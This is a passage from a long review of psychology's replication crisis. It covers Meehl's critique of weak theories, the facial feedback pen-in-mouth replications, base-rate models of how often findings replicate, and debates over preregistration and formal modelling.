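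Serlin and Lapsley's *Rationality in Psychological Research* answered Meehl with a partial remedy, the good-enough principle, under which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference has to be to matter. Suppose the theory in the made-up field passes only if the effect is significantly larger than 0.2. A worthless theory would then pass at most about 16 percent of the time, however many people took part. That test is still fairly lenient, but it's much better than tossing a coin.

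### How a theory survives failed tests

A failed prediction may be due to an auxiliary assumption and not the theory, as it was with Newton's planets, and it is often hard to tell which. Meehl's *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990) gives an example of how hard this can be. A psychologist has a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. To cause stress, the psychologist falsely tells some students they got an F on an exam. To measure the need for company, the psychologist has them make up stories about pictures and scores the stories for signs of it.

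The prediction now depends on at least four things besides the theory. The stories have to measure the need for company. The bad news has to make students anxious, but an A student might get angry instead, and a student who is used to failing might not care. The bad news must not affect the stories in any other way. And the research assistant has to treat everybody alike.

Suppose the theory has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each of the four assumptions independently has an 80 percent chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is then about 41 percent. Suppose also that if the theory or any assumption is wrong, the prediction still comes true half the time, as in Meehl's urns. A failed prediction should then lower the probability of the theory from 50 to about 37 percent, and a successful one should raise it to about 58 percent, so neither result should change anyone's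 mind by much.

This calculation is generous because it assumes that the psychologist can list the assumptions. Meehl calls the steps from a theory to a prediction a "derivation chain", and he thinks almost none of these chains in clinical, personality and social psychology are tight. Researchers fill the gaps with common sense or the everyday meaning of a word like "introvert", and don't write these premises down. When the prediction fails, they can always find an unwritten premise that might have been wrong.

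In 1967 Meehl described how a researcher can build a career on a weak theory. When the first experiment fails, the researcher blames an assumption about the method. The second experiment tests that assumption but relies on new ones, which the researcher can blame if it fails too. After ten years the researcher has a long list of publications that looks like a coherent research programme, but none of them has supported or refuted the theory.

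Meehl (1978) argued in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* that psychologists generally abandon theories in these areas because they are baffled and bored, without ever showing that the theories are false. One of his examples is the "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. A reviewer of 196 papers from the 1960s concluded that they cast doubt on the idea itself, and that the original question was still open after ten years of research.

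Meehl blamed this partly on bad habits and partly on the subject itself. In the same paper he listed 20 reasons why the human mind is hard to study. One is that the events that shape a personality often leave no record. He also limited his 1990 argument to explanatory theories in the "soft" areas of psychology, tested with correlations or with experiments that depend on differences between people. He was not claiming that psychological theory in general is weak, and his argument doesn't apply to practical questions such as whether a test score predicts suicide risk.

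Within those limits, though, his argument implies that even if replication projects always found that one group scores higher than another, the result might provide almost no support for the theory that led researchers to look for it.

### Findings that don't accumulate and claims that can't be wrong

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue in *A Problem in Theory* (2019) that psychology lacks frameworks that generate hypotheses across many topics. Without such frameworks, researchers take their hypotheses from personal intuition and the folk beliefs of their own culture, and the results don't build into a coherent body of knowledge. Feest (2024), in *What is the Replication Crisis a Crisis Of?*, quotes their comparison with building a house, in which better methods will supply "solid stones" but somebody still needs a plan.

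A framework would also help researchers decide which results to check. If a chemist reports a reaction that creates energy from nothing, other chemists will look for a mistake before trying to explain the result. A psychologist who reads that the smell of peppermint improves memory has no comparable basis for judging whether the result is surprising. Muthukrishna and Henrich favour dual inheritance theory, a framework that explains human behaviour as the product of both genetic and cultural evolution.

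They are probably right that this would help researchers choose better hypotheses, but a framework can also mislead. Researchers who expect a result tend to examine it less carefully, so a false finding that fits the framework could survive longer. And a theory as broad as dual inheritance is little help with the details that replicators argue over, such as whether a laboratory was too warm.

Anne Scheel, Leonid Tiokhin, Peter Isager and Daniël Lakens made a different complaint in a 2021 paper, arguing that psychologists test hypotheses too early. As Feest summarizes the argument, the derivation chain from theory to prediction is underspecified, so researchers often can't agree on what a result means. The four recommend spending more time on forming concepts, checking that measures work, and finding out where an effect occurs. Scheel went further in 2022 in *Why Most Psychological Research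 Findings Are Not Even Wrong*, whose title is a reply to Ioannidis. She argued that most published claims are so vague that no evidence could show them to be false.

If that is true, many disputes about replication cannot be settled, because there is no definite claim to replicate. But vagueness is a matter of degree. In research on smiling, for example, one paper contains a claim specific enough for 17 laboratories to test and a broader one that nobody knows how to test.

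### The facial feedback hypothesis

According to the facial feedback hypothesis, which goes back to Charles Darwin, people's facial expressions influence their emotions, so smiling makes them feel happier. The obvious way to test this is to ask people to smile and then ask how they feel, but they may guess what the experimenter wants to hear.

In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper found a way around this. They told participants that they were studying how people with injuries or disabilities do tasks with parts of the body not normally used for them. Some participants held a pen between their teeth, which makes the face smile, and others held it with their lips, which prevents a smile. While holding the pen, they rated how funny some cartoons were on a scale from 0 to 9. The average rating was 5.14 with the teeth and 4.32 with the lips, a gap of 0.82. The study became a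 textbook classic and had 1,370 citations by May 2016.

Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories in eight countries. Each laboratory planned to test at least 50 people per condition, followed the same protocol, and fixed the analysis in advance. After strict exclusions, 1,894 participants remained. The gap was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16. It was in the predicted direction in nine of the 17 laboratories, and no laboratory found a gap as large as 0.82.

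The replicators had changed several details. They used new cartoons, which 120 students had rated beforehand as moderately funny, and gave the instructions by video to stop experimenters from influencing participants. They asked how amused people felt, because a second experiment in 1988 had found the effect only for feelings. They also filmed participants to check that they held the pen correctly.

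Strack objected to the camera, among other things. People who know they are being filmed may become self-conscious and pay less attention to how they feel. Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018), in *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*, tested this with 200 people in Israel. They assigned 50 people to each of four groups, which held a pen in their teeth or lips, with or without a camera present. They found a significant effect without the camera but not with it.

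The evidence for this solution is weaker than it looks. To show that the camera matters, a study has to show that the gap is larger without it than with it. A significant result without the camera and a non-significant result with it don't establish this, just as p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 don't conflict. Noah and colleagues calculated that they needed more than 120 people in each group to detect the difference between the two gaps. They chose 50 per group because they mainly wanted to know whether the effect appears without a camera. If the true gaps were 0.82 and 0.03, a study of that size would have had about a 40 percent chance of finding a significant difference between them.

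*Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* (2026) mentions further support from Marsh and colleagues, who found the effect among undergraduates without filming them. But because they filmed no one, their study can't show whether filming changes the effect. A 2019 meta-analysis of 286 results from about 140 studies found a small average effect of facial feedback, 0.20 standard deviations. The average was 0.17 in studies where people knew about the filming and 0.24 in the others, a small difference.

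*An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* (Phaf and Rotteveel, 2023) proposes almost the opposite explanation, that a smile affects people's feelings when somebody else is there, because smiling is a social signal. In 1988 an experimenter was present, but in 2016 the participants sat alone with a screen. Phaf and Rotteveel sorted some of the studies in the meta-analysis by whether other people were present, and found medium-sized effects with company and small ones without. With company, people who knew about a camera showed a larger effect, which contradicts Strack's explanation. Marsh and colleagues ran their study in a classroom, so it fits this explanation as well as his. Phaf and Rotteveel regrouped old studies after seeing the results, and they admit that they can't draw firm conclusions.

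In *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, Coles, March and colleagues (2022) reported a study by the Many Smiles Collaboration, which included supporters and critics of the hypothesis as well as people with no strong opinion. Strack was a co-author. The group first agreed on the conditions in which the effect should appear if it is real. They then tested 3,878 people in 19 countries, all online because of the pandemic and without video recording. Participants thought the study was about how movement affects mathematical ability.

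Each person made a happy face and a neutral face for five seconds each and rated their happiness on a scale from 1 to 7. In a third of the design, participants copied photographs of smiling actors. In another third, they were told which muscles to move, and in the rest they used the pen. Half of the participants also looked at pleasant pictures. For the main analysis, the team excluded anyone who showed any sign of guessing the hypothesis. After this and other exclusions, 1,504 people remained.

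People who copied a smile were 0.49 points happier than when they made a neutral face, and people who moved individual muscles were 0.40 points happier. In the pen task the difference was 0.04 points (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). When the team relaxed its exclusions, the pen effect rose to 0.14 and became clearly significant, but the analysis then included people who may have guessed the study's purpose. Across all three tasks the effect was 0.31 points, about the same as the effect of looking at the pleasant pictures.

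The evidence therefore supports the broad claim that posing a smile makes people a little happier, but support for the claim about pens is much weaker. The 2022 result also counts somewhat against the camera explanation, because there was no filming and the pen still had almost no effect. It isn't decisive, since Coles and colleagues asked about happiness instead of amusement, and their participants did not hold the pose while rating their feelings.

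### Would better theory have settled it sooner?

Until 2016 the main obstacle was method, because nobody had repeated the 1988 experiment with the same design and measure. A careful study with 400 participants would probably have shown by 1990 that the effect was much smaller than 0.82, and it would have required no new theory.

After the 2016 replication failed, weak theory became the bigger problem. The facial feedback hypothesis predicted a direction but no size, and psychologists had two different ideas of how it might work. People might notice that they are smiling and infer that they are happy, or the muscles might set off the rest of the emotion automatically. Holding a pen in the teeth was supposed to make people smile without realizing it, so it should do very little if the effect depends on inference. In that case the 2016 result is what we should expect, but it is a serious problem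 if the effect is automatic. Because nobody had committed to either view, psychologists could not use the failure to decide between them.

The decision to film participants is another example of the theory's weakness. According to Noah and colleagues, an expert on facial feedback suggested the camera while reviewing the protocol. If the theory had specified that attention to one's own feelings is essential, that expert might have seen the problem with filming before 17 laboratories collected their data.

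Better theory alone would not have been enough, because a small study cannot reliably detect an effect of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The Many Smiles Collaboration succeeded as far as it did because it combined agreed predictions with a large sample. Even so, the team wrongly predicted that the three tasks would work equally well and that the effect would be larger with pleasant pictures, so the theory is still weak.

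Wagenmakers and colleagues sensibly suggest that anyone who blames a failed replication on an overlooked difference between the studies should show in an experiment, preferably a preregistered one, that this difference changes the result. Noah and colleagues came close to doing this, but with too few participants.

### What a researcher would do differently

One proposed cure is formal modelling, which means writing a theory as equations or a computer program. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin illustrate the benefit with pizzas in a 2021 paper. Many people would choose two 12-inch pizzas over one 18-inch pizza because two seems like more. Writing down the formula for the area of a circle shows that the two small pizzas total about 226 square inches and the large one about 254.

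The camera explanation could benefit from the same treatment. A researcher might write

gap = b × w

If the gap in funniness ratings between holding a pen in the teeth and holding it in the lips is w × b, then b is the gap for somebody who relies fully on bodily sensations when judging a cartoon, and w, between 0 and 1, is how far a person relies on them. Taken at face value, the gap was 0.82 without a camera and at most 0.16 with one, the top of the 2016 confidence interval. A camera would therefore have to reduce w by at least about 80 percent. Researchers could look for such a large change in other judgements that depend on bodily sensations, without pens or cartoons. The verbal explanation, that people who feel observed rely less on internal cues, doesn't specify how large the change must be.

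Iris van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio, also writing in 2021, want much of this work to come before any experiment. The researcher starts with something people can do, such as recognizing an emotion in a face, and describes it as a function from inputs to outputs. The researcher then checks whether a brain could compute that function with the time and resources it has. If it would take centuries, the theory is wrong, and the researcher learns this before testing any participants.

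In the same year, Denny Borsboom and colleagues divided theory construction into five steps, using research on intelligence as the example. The researcher first chooses the phenomenon to explain, here the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The researcher then proposes a rough explanation, for instance that different abilities help one another grow during childhood, turns it into equations, checks whether the equations reproduce the pattern, and finally judges whether the whole theory is simple and plausible enough to keep. Passing the fourth step doesn't favor this theory over a rival that assumes a single general intelligence, because the rival also reproduces the pattern. Data can distinguish the two theories only if they disagree about something else.

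Meehl proposed testing theories with riskier predictions. Ideally, researchers would estimate the same number by several independent methods and check whether the answers agree. Where that is impossible, he suggested predicting a range, an ordering of several groups, or the shape of a curve. A theory of why walking helps arithmetic might predict that the benefit rises until 20 minutes and then falls as people get tired. If the theory is worthless, that prediction is much less likely to be correct than the prediction that walkers will do better. A researcher who is serious about falsifying a theory would also write down beforehand which result would make them give it up.

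All of these remedies can be tried too early. Meehl himself warned in 1967 against forcing psychologists to build quantitative theories before they know enough. Freek Oude Maatman has argued that formal modelling cannot solve the theory crisis. A model still needs assumptions to connect its variables to an experiment, and the equation above doesn't include a method for measuring w.

### Other diagnoses

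Many reformers think the main problem is simpler than weak theory, because questionable research practices fill the literature with false findings whether the theories are good or bad. They recommend preregistration and larger samples, which a laboratory can adopt quickly, whereas nobody knows how to produce a good theory on demand. Even a precise theory would not protect anyone from selectively reported data. The facial feedback case supports the reformers up to 2016 and the advocates of theory after that, and a field can adopt both programmes.

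Feest thinks that both miss something about psychology's subject matter. She starts from the psychologist Jill Morawski's distinction between reformers, who look for stable effects, and challengers, who see the mind as complex and sensitive to context. In her view, both groups face the same difficulty, because even data that replicate perfectly are useful only if they bear on the phenomenon the researcher wants to study, and many factors inside and outside a person can prevent that. She argues that psychologists should study this sensitivity for its own sake, as part of how people respond to their surroundings, instead of only trying to eliminate it.

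Feest's main example is the camera. She argues that a better theory of emotion would not have helped, because awareness of being filmed is not part of emotion. This is a good objection to the idea that each topic needs only its own theory. However, Feest treats it as established that filming made the effect disappear, and the evidence for that is one underpowered study. This also shows a risk in her position, since psychologists who expect everything to depend on context will be tempted to accept the first contextual explanation offered for a failed replication. Feest partly guards against this by insisting that data confounded for one hypothesis don't automatically count as evidence for another.

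A third group thinks psychologists should establish stable phenomena before they try to explain them. For example, they should check whether holding a pen in the teeth makes cartoons funnier before they theorize about why. Rubin, in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, quotes Nak and colleagues (2026), who see the big replication projects as a move in this direction because the projects aimed to find out which effects are real, not to test theories. This view also fits the advice of Borsboom, one of Nak's co-authors, whose first step requires phenomena to explain. But, as with the infant studies, deciding which variations count as the same phenomenon takes a little theory.

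Mark Rubin doubts that there is much of a crisis. The 55 percent success rate that Tyner and colleagues reported is low only in comparison with some proper rate, which nobody knows. How bad a failure looks also depends on one's philosophy of science. For Karl Popper, a theory that makes a false prediction is refuted, which is a success because scientists have learned something. For Imre Lakatos, scientists may blame an auxiliary assumption, keep the core of the theory and look for a condition they had overlooked. Rubin concluded in a 2025 paper that the replication crisis is less of a crisis for Lakatos than for Popper, because failed replications don't logically refute anything on Lakatos's account.

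Rubin is right that a failed replication can lead to a discovery, as it did with the frogs. But Lakatos required each amendment to a theory to predict something new, and some of those predictions to come true. He called a research programme degenerating if its theories were only patched after each failure. The seasonal explanation of the frog experiments passed this test. The camera explanation did make a new prediction, but support for it rests mainly on the 2018 study, and the pen still had little effect when Many Smiles left the cameras out. If many psychological theories have survived only through amendments that nobody tested properly, Lakatos would also have had reason to worry.

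## How weak theory lowers the odds that a finding will replicate

A loose link between a theory and its predictions makes the theory hard to refute. It can also make individual findings less likely to be true, and therefore less likely to replicate. Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) use probability to explain why in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*. If a theory doesn't specify where its effects should appear, researchers have to test many ideas, most of which are wrong, and too many of the wrong ones meet the usual statistical standards.

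### Searching for effects and testing theories

Oberauer and Lewandowsky illustrate this with a theory they combined from several real ones, in which people ground abstract concepts in bodily states and movements, so a movement can activate a concept and influence related judgements. Researchers reported, for example, that people who turned rolls of kitchen paper clockwise scored higher on openness to experience, and that people who had held a cup of hot coffee rated a stranger as a warmer person. Other teams failed to replicate either result.

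The theory doesn't specify which movement activates which concept, or which judgements will change. It implies only that some of a vast number of combinations will work. If the kitchen roll experiment fails, the researcher can reasonably conclude that this was the wrong combination and try another. Oberauer and Lewandowsky call this discovery-oriented research. They don't consider it bad science, since astronomers look for planets around other stars in much the same way. The problem arises when researchers search a large space of possibilities, test each one once, and accept any result with a p-value below 0.05.

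In theory-testing research, the theory implies that an effect must occur under stated conditions. For example, SIMPLE is a mathematical theory of memory in which events are easier to recall when they are more distinct from one another in time. A longer delay before recall makes events less distinct, so recall must get worse. Because this prediction follows from the theory's equations, the evidence against it that Lewandowsky and two colleagues reported in 2004 counts against the theory.

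Most research falls between these extremes. Where a theory falls depends on how many extra assumptions researchers need to derive the prediction from it, and on how believable those assumptions are.

### The chance that a significant finding is true

Let T be the theory and X the hypothesis that one particular effect exists. The base rate, P(X), is the probability that X is true before anybody collects data. It depends on how likely the effect is if the theory is true, written P(X|T), and how likely it is if the theory is false:

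P(X) = P(X|T) × P(T) + P(X|not T) × P(not T)

Oberauer and Lewandowsky assume that the theory has a 50 percent chance of being true in both kinds of research. In discovery-oriented research, they assume the effect has a 10 percent chance of existing if the theory is true and a 2 percent chance if it is false, which makes the base rate 0.06. In theory-testing research, they assume the effect is certain if the theory is true and has a 20 percent chance if it is false, because other theories may predict it too. This makes the base rate 0.6. In both cases the effect is five times as likely if the theory is true, so a confirmed effect would support the theory equally well.

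Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a significant finding is true:

P(X|significant) = power × P(X) / [power × P(X) + α × P(not X)]

Here α is the false-positive rate, which Oberauer and Lewandowsky set at 0.05, and the power is 0.8. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses. In discovery-oriented research, 60 are true, and 48 of those produce significant results. Of the 940 false ones, 47 also do. So 48 of the 95 significant findings, or 51 percent, are true. In theory-testing research, 480 significant findings are true and 20 are false, so 96 percent are true.

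| | Discovery-oriented | Theory-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a significant finding is true | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Belief in the theory after a significant result (0.50 before) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Belief in the theory after a non-significant result (0.50 before) | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The last row shows why failures are so uninformative in discovery-oriented research. Any one effect would probably be absent even if the theory were true, so its absence is only weak evidence against the theory. In theory-testing research, the absence of the effect would refute the theory. A failed study lowers belief in the theory to 0.20 rather than zero because the study had a 20 percent chance of missing a real effect.

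### How often replications would succeed

Oberauer and Lewandowsky's numbers can be used to calculate how often replications would succeed, though they don't do so themselves. Suppose each replication has a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The success rate would be 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.05, or about 43 percent, in discovery-oriented research and about 77 percent in theory-testing research. This calculation assumes no dishonesty or carelessness in either field.

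Suppose questionable research practices raise the false-positive rate of the original studies to 0.20 but do not affect the replications. The replication success rates then fall to about 20 and 69 percent.

| Original studies | Discovery-oriented | Theory-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, threshold of 0.05 | 43% | 77% |
| Questionable practices, false-positive rate of 0.20 | 20% | 69% |
| Honest, threshold of 0.005 | 73% | 80% |

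Bad methods and weak theory therefore compound each other. Questionable practices lower the replication rate by 8 percentage points in the theory-testing field and by 23 in the discovery-oriented field, because the discovery-oriented field tests far more false hypotheses that such practices can turn into findings.

The bottom row of the table is less favourable to the theory diagnosis. Benjamin and colleagues proposed in 2018 lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. According to Oberauer and Lewandowsky, keeping the power at 0.8 would take samples about 70 percent larger. In discovery-oriented research, the share of significant findings that are true would rise from 51 to 91 percent, which would close most of the gap between the two fields without any improvement in theory. But a failed test in the discovery-oriented field would still lower belief in the theory only to 0.48,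 so the stricter threshold would not make findings informative about a vague theory.

Researchers can use the same model to decide whether to repeat a successful study or test something else the theory predicts. In theory-testing research, a successful replication raises belief in the theory from 0.80 to 0.83, while a successful test of a second prediction raises it to 0.94. In discovery-oriented research, belief ends up slightly higher after a successful replication (0.81) than after a successful test of a second prediction (0.79), because the first finding was so doubtful. Oberauer and Lewandowsky accept that direct replication is still the way to establish whether a particular effect is real.

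### Ioannidis's formula

The base-rate argument comes from Ioannidis's 2005 essay. Ioannidis worked with R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses in a field, and showed that a significant finding is true with probability

power × R / (power × R + α)

As before, most significant findings are false whenever power × R is smaller than α, where R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses (60/940 in the discovery-oriented example). With an α of 0.05, this happens if fewer than about one hypothesis in 17 is true at a power of 0.8, or fewer than one in five at a power of 0.2.

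Ioannidis also added a term for bias, u, the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. Bias raises the false-positive rate from α to α + u × (1 − α), so a u of about 0.16 raises it from 0.05 to 0.20.

According to *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026), most findings in exploratory research will be false with or without the bias term, even if experimental design and practice are sound. The paper proposes recognizing the role of validation studies, which check findings before anyone relies on them. The 43 percent in the example above illustrates this, since it involves no bias.

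In Ioannidis's formula, R is a given property of a field. Oberauer and Lewandowsky add that R might be low because the field's theories suggest hypotheses without implying them. But nobody can observe R directly. The figures of 0.06 and 0.6 are illustrations, and the model gives no way to tell which is closer to the truth in, say, social psychology.

### A tight link to an improbable theory

In the model, the base rate depends on both the theory's plausibility and its link to the hypothesis. Suppose a theory strictly implies an effect but has only a 5 percent chance of being true, and the effect has a 2 percent chance of existing if the theory is false. The base rate is then 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.069, and a significant finding is true with probability 0.54. This is hardly better than in discovery-oriented research, even though the theory strictly implies the effect.

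The psychologist Klaus Fiedler similarly objected in 2017 that any one formal model is unlikely to be true, because all of its many specific assumptions have to be right. Oberauer and Lewandowsky reply that several models often imply the same effect. If four rival models each have a 5 percent chance of being true and all predict the effect, its base rate is at least 20 percent, and a significant finding then has an 80 percent chance of being true. This answers Fiedler's objection for predictions the models share, but they don't share the novel predictions that would single out one model as the best, so those predictions remain risky.

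A tight link between a theory and its predictions is still useful when the theory is improbable, because a failed test lowers belief in the theory from 5 percent to about 1 percent. Researchers can then discard the theory after one good experiment instead of working on it for ten years.

Researchers could replicate nearly everything by testing only what everybody already knows, so a high base rate of true hypotheses is not a goal in itself. Oberauer and Lewandowsky suggest that the ideal hypothesis is one that about half the credible models imply, because either result then rules out about half of them.

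The model also treats every effect as either present or absent. If Meehl was right that some difference almost always exists, few findings are false in this sense. The typical failure would then be an effect that is tiny or goes in the opposite direction, and the percentages above would have to be calculated differently.

### True findings that fail and false ones that recur

All these calculations assume that a false finding replicates 5 percent of the time, which is correct if chance alone produced it. But a false finding can also come from something present in every study, as with the three nouns and three verbs that gave the same misleading gap whenever a team reused them.

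Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues (2018), in *Openness and Reproducibility*, use an example to show that a replicable result can be false. Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate what share of a population of ravens is black, but its method always gives the answer one half, whatever birds it observes. Its result will replicate perfectly and will usually be false. Something similar could happen by accident if two laboratories used the same faulty software and confirmed each other's results.

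Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, define a result's "reproducibility rate" as the share of repeated studies that would return it. Since each study has new data, this is a rate of replication in the National Academies' sense. The rate depends on the process that actually generates the data, the model the researchers assume, and the methods they use. The paper proves that the rate can be arbitrarily close to 0 for a true result and arbitrarily close to 1 for a false one.

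Their main example is a study of how one quantity affects another. The true slope is 20, so each extra unit of the first quantity adds 20 to the second. The researchers measure the first quantity with random error and ignore this in their analysis, which flattens the estimated slope. In a simulated sample of 100, their analysis gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.94 to 12.37, while the correct model gave 19.86 to 20.21. Another team using the same analysis and an equally noisy instrument would also wrongly estimate a slope of about 10.

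A larger sample makes this worse, because it narrows the interval around the wrong value. The researchers can avoid the error only if they understand their instrument, which is a matter of theory in the broad sense. This supports the theory diagnosis differently from Oberauer and Lewandowsky's model, because in this case weak theory leads to findings that replicate even though they are wrong.

In an earlier simulation, reported in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018) tested whether a community whose results replicate also finds the truth. Simulated scientists searched among 14 statistical models, one of which generated the data. At each step, a scientist proposed a model and compared it with the current consensus on new data, and the better-scoring model became the consensus. Some scientists proposed small changes to the consensus, some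 only made it more complex, some proposed any model at random, and some repeated the previous experiment.

Across all the simulations, the rate of successful replication had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how long the community held the true model. Communities dominated by scientists who added complications replicated their results almost perfectly but rarely held the true model. They kept comparing models that were wrong and very different from each other, so they chose the same wrong one each time. Communities dominated by scientists who proposed models at random found the true model quickly and kept it for long periods, but their results replicated less often.

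This simulation shows that replication and truth do not always go together, but not how often they diverge in real science. Devezer and colleagues ask readers to interpret the results with care because a single experiment in the simulation is enough to overturn the consensus. They also find that true results do replicate when the true model is among the candidates, the signal is strong enough to detect, and the method suits the data.

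Buzbas, Devezer and Baumgaertner (2023) prove in *The logical structure of experiments lays the foundation for a theory* that if researchers keep repeating a study exactly, the observed success rate converges to the true one. If the repetitions differ in some way that matters, it converges to a different rate, which reflects those differences as well as the result.

### What a failure rate can't reveal

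Suppose 43 percent of a replication project's attempts succeed. Weak theory with honest methods would produce this rate, as in the discovery-oriented example. A field with much better hypotheses, 20 percent of them true, would have the same rate if questionable practices raised its false-positive rate to 0.20. So would a theory-testing field with honest original studies, if the replications were so small that their power was only 45 percent. The rate alone can't distinguish these fields, which need quite different remedies.

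Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, prove a related result about vague theories. A theory rarely specifies everything an experimenter must decide, such as the participants, materials and instruments. Each laboratory fills in the gaps differently, and each version of the experiment has its own chance of success. Buzbas and Devezer write μ for the average of these chances and ρ for how much they vary, on a scale from 0 to 1. A vaguer theory leaves more room for variation and so raises ρ, though sloppy execution can raise it too.

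If researchers attempt each version once and record only success or failure, their data contain no information about ρ. Suppose every finding in one field replicates half the time, while in a second field half the findings always replicate and the rest never do. One attempt per finding gives a success rate of about 50 percent in both fields. Two attempts at the same finding would always agree in the second field but only half the time in the first.

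Buzbas and Devezer also consider what happens if all the replications in a project share a single draw from the range of possible success rates. The project is then worth far fewer independent replications than it contains:

effective number = m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If the correlation between replication outcomes (ρ) is 0.10, 100 replications provide about as much information as 9 independent ones, and the 274 in Tyner and colleagues' project provide about as much as 10. From this and related results, they conclude that success rates cannot establish whether there is a replication crisis.

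That goes too far. They acknowledge that replication projects don't follow this model, because each laboratory makes its own choices. In the model they consider realistic, the average success rate becomes more precise as replications are added, as usual. A low average is therefore real evidence about the sampled studies, although it can't explain the failures.

The verdict on whether a single finding replicated can also mislead. Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, compare two imaginary pairs of studies. In one pair, a precise study finds a clear effect and a noisy study finds almost nothing. In the other, two noisy studies agree. When they combine the evidence within each pair, the probability that the underlying effect is larger than a small threshold is almost the same, 0.81 in the first pair and 0.80 in the second. Yet somebody who only compared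 the results would say that only the second pair replicated.

### Does preregistration help?

In 2012 Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues sharply distinguished confirmatory research, in which researchers fix the hypothesis and analysis before they see the data, from exploratory research, in which they don't. They called statistics "wonky" if researchers test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. Preregistration is supposed to keep confirmatory and exploratory research separate.

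In the success rates above, preregistration can at best move a field from the row with questionable practices to the row with honest ones, which would raise the success rate of discovery-oriented research from 20 to 43 percent. That is a large gain, but it would not change the base rate, because registering a hypothesis doesn't make it more probable.

Oberauer and Lewandowsky argue that whether a hypothesis came before or after the data matters less than the reasons for it. In one of their examples, a researcher preregisters the prediction that people who leap over a gap in the floor will think of a "leap of faith" and score higher on a religiosity questionnaire, and gets a significant result. Another researcher explores data from a memory experiment and notices that when people confuse two words from a list, the words tend to have been close together. This researcher later learns that a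 well-supported family of memory theories implies exactly this pattern. Although only the first study is confirmatory, the second is better evidence for its theory.

This is convincing, but it assumes that the memory theories already have strong support and that the implication is strict. With dozens of loose theories available, a researcher who notices a pattern can nearly always find one that fits it.

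Oberauer and Lewandowsky have a similar worry about preregistered analysis plans. Suppose there are 50 equally reasonable ways to analyse a dataset, and ten colleagues each preregister one at random. All ten then run all 50 analyses and get the same mixed results. If each gives more weight to the one they preregistered, they may reach different conclusions from identical evidence. Oberauer and Lewandowsky would rather researchers ran a wide range of reasonable analyses and reported how well the results agree, an approach called multiverse analysis. They still recommend preregistration as a guard against hindsight and cherry-picking.

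Devezer and colleagues (2021) argue that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid statistics. Researchers can use the data to choose a test, provided that they adjust the test accordingly. For example, suppose a team compares two groups and decides which one to predict will score higher only after seeing which one did. The usual cutoff for a one-sided test, 1.645 standard errors, would then give false positives 10 percent of the time instead of 5. Raising the cutoff to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5 percent. Preregistration also doesn't turn a bad plan into a good one, and researchers don't always follow their plans. A study of 16 preregistered papers in *Psychological Science* found that researchers often departed from them.

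The mathematics is right, but the adjustment requires a complete account of every choice that depended on the data. Researchers who try twenty analyses and report one have not given that account, and they may not remember all twenty. Preregistration is therefore useful, even if it isn't necessary, because a public plan lets readers see some of what needs adjusting.

Other critics doubt the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research itself. Rubin (2025) points out that neither statistical theory nor the philosophy of science has an agreed formal definition of it. In *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, Rubin and Donkin (2022) make the title's claim only for some situations and do not say that it is typically true. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, object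 that Wagenmakers and colleagues in effect permit invalid statistics and selective reporting as long as researchers label them exploratory. They write that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or reliable equipment, and that scientists who explore should likewise use good tools, search systematically and state their assumptions.

Szollosi and Donkin (2021) argue in *Arrested Theory Development* that advocates of preregistration have misidentified the cause of psychology's replication problems. Good theories are "hard to vary", meaning that researchers can't easily adapt them to explain anything that happens. Szollosi and Donkin think the abundance of flexible theories explains the replication problems better than any failure to separate exploratory from confirmatory research, and that the popular reforms of method don't address this abundance.

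They are right that we learn little about a flexible theory from a preregistered prediction, since the researcher could just as easily have predicted the opposite. But their explanation of the replication problems is too one-sided. In the example above, questionable practices cut the success rate of discovery-oriented research by more than half, and a stricter threshold raised it to 73 percent, with no change in the theory's flexibility.

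Oberauer and Lewandowsky advise researchers with loose theories to use large samples and repeat their studies before announcing a discovery. They advise those who want to test a theory to formalize it, which can also reveal that it doesn't imply what its author thought. If a preregistered prediction comes true and someone then shows that the theory rules out that result, the result is evidence against the theory.

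They even describe how to test the theory about movements and concepts without knowing which combinations should work. Its supporters would have to state in advance what proportion of plausible combinations produce a real effect, say 10 percent. Many laboratories would then test a representative sample of combinations. With 100 experiments at the usual power and threshold, about 12 or 13 should reach significance if the supporters are right, and about 5 if no combination works. The result could count against the theory as well as for it, but laboratories would have to repeat the significant findings to learn which were real.

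## What large replication projects have found

Oberauer and Lewandowsky had to assume their base rates, so the replication rates from their model are only illustrations. Since 2015, several large teams have measured real rates by repeating many published studies and counting how often the results recur. In the social and behavioural sciences, about half of the results usually recur, and the effects in the repeated studies are typically half their original size or smaller.

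### The projects from 2015 to 2021

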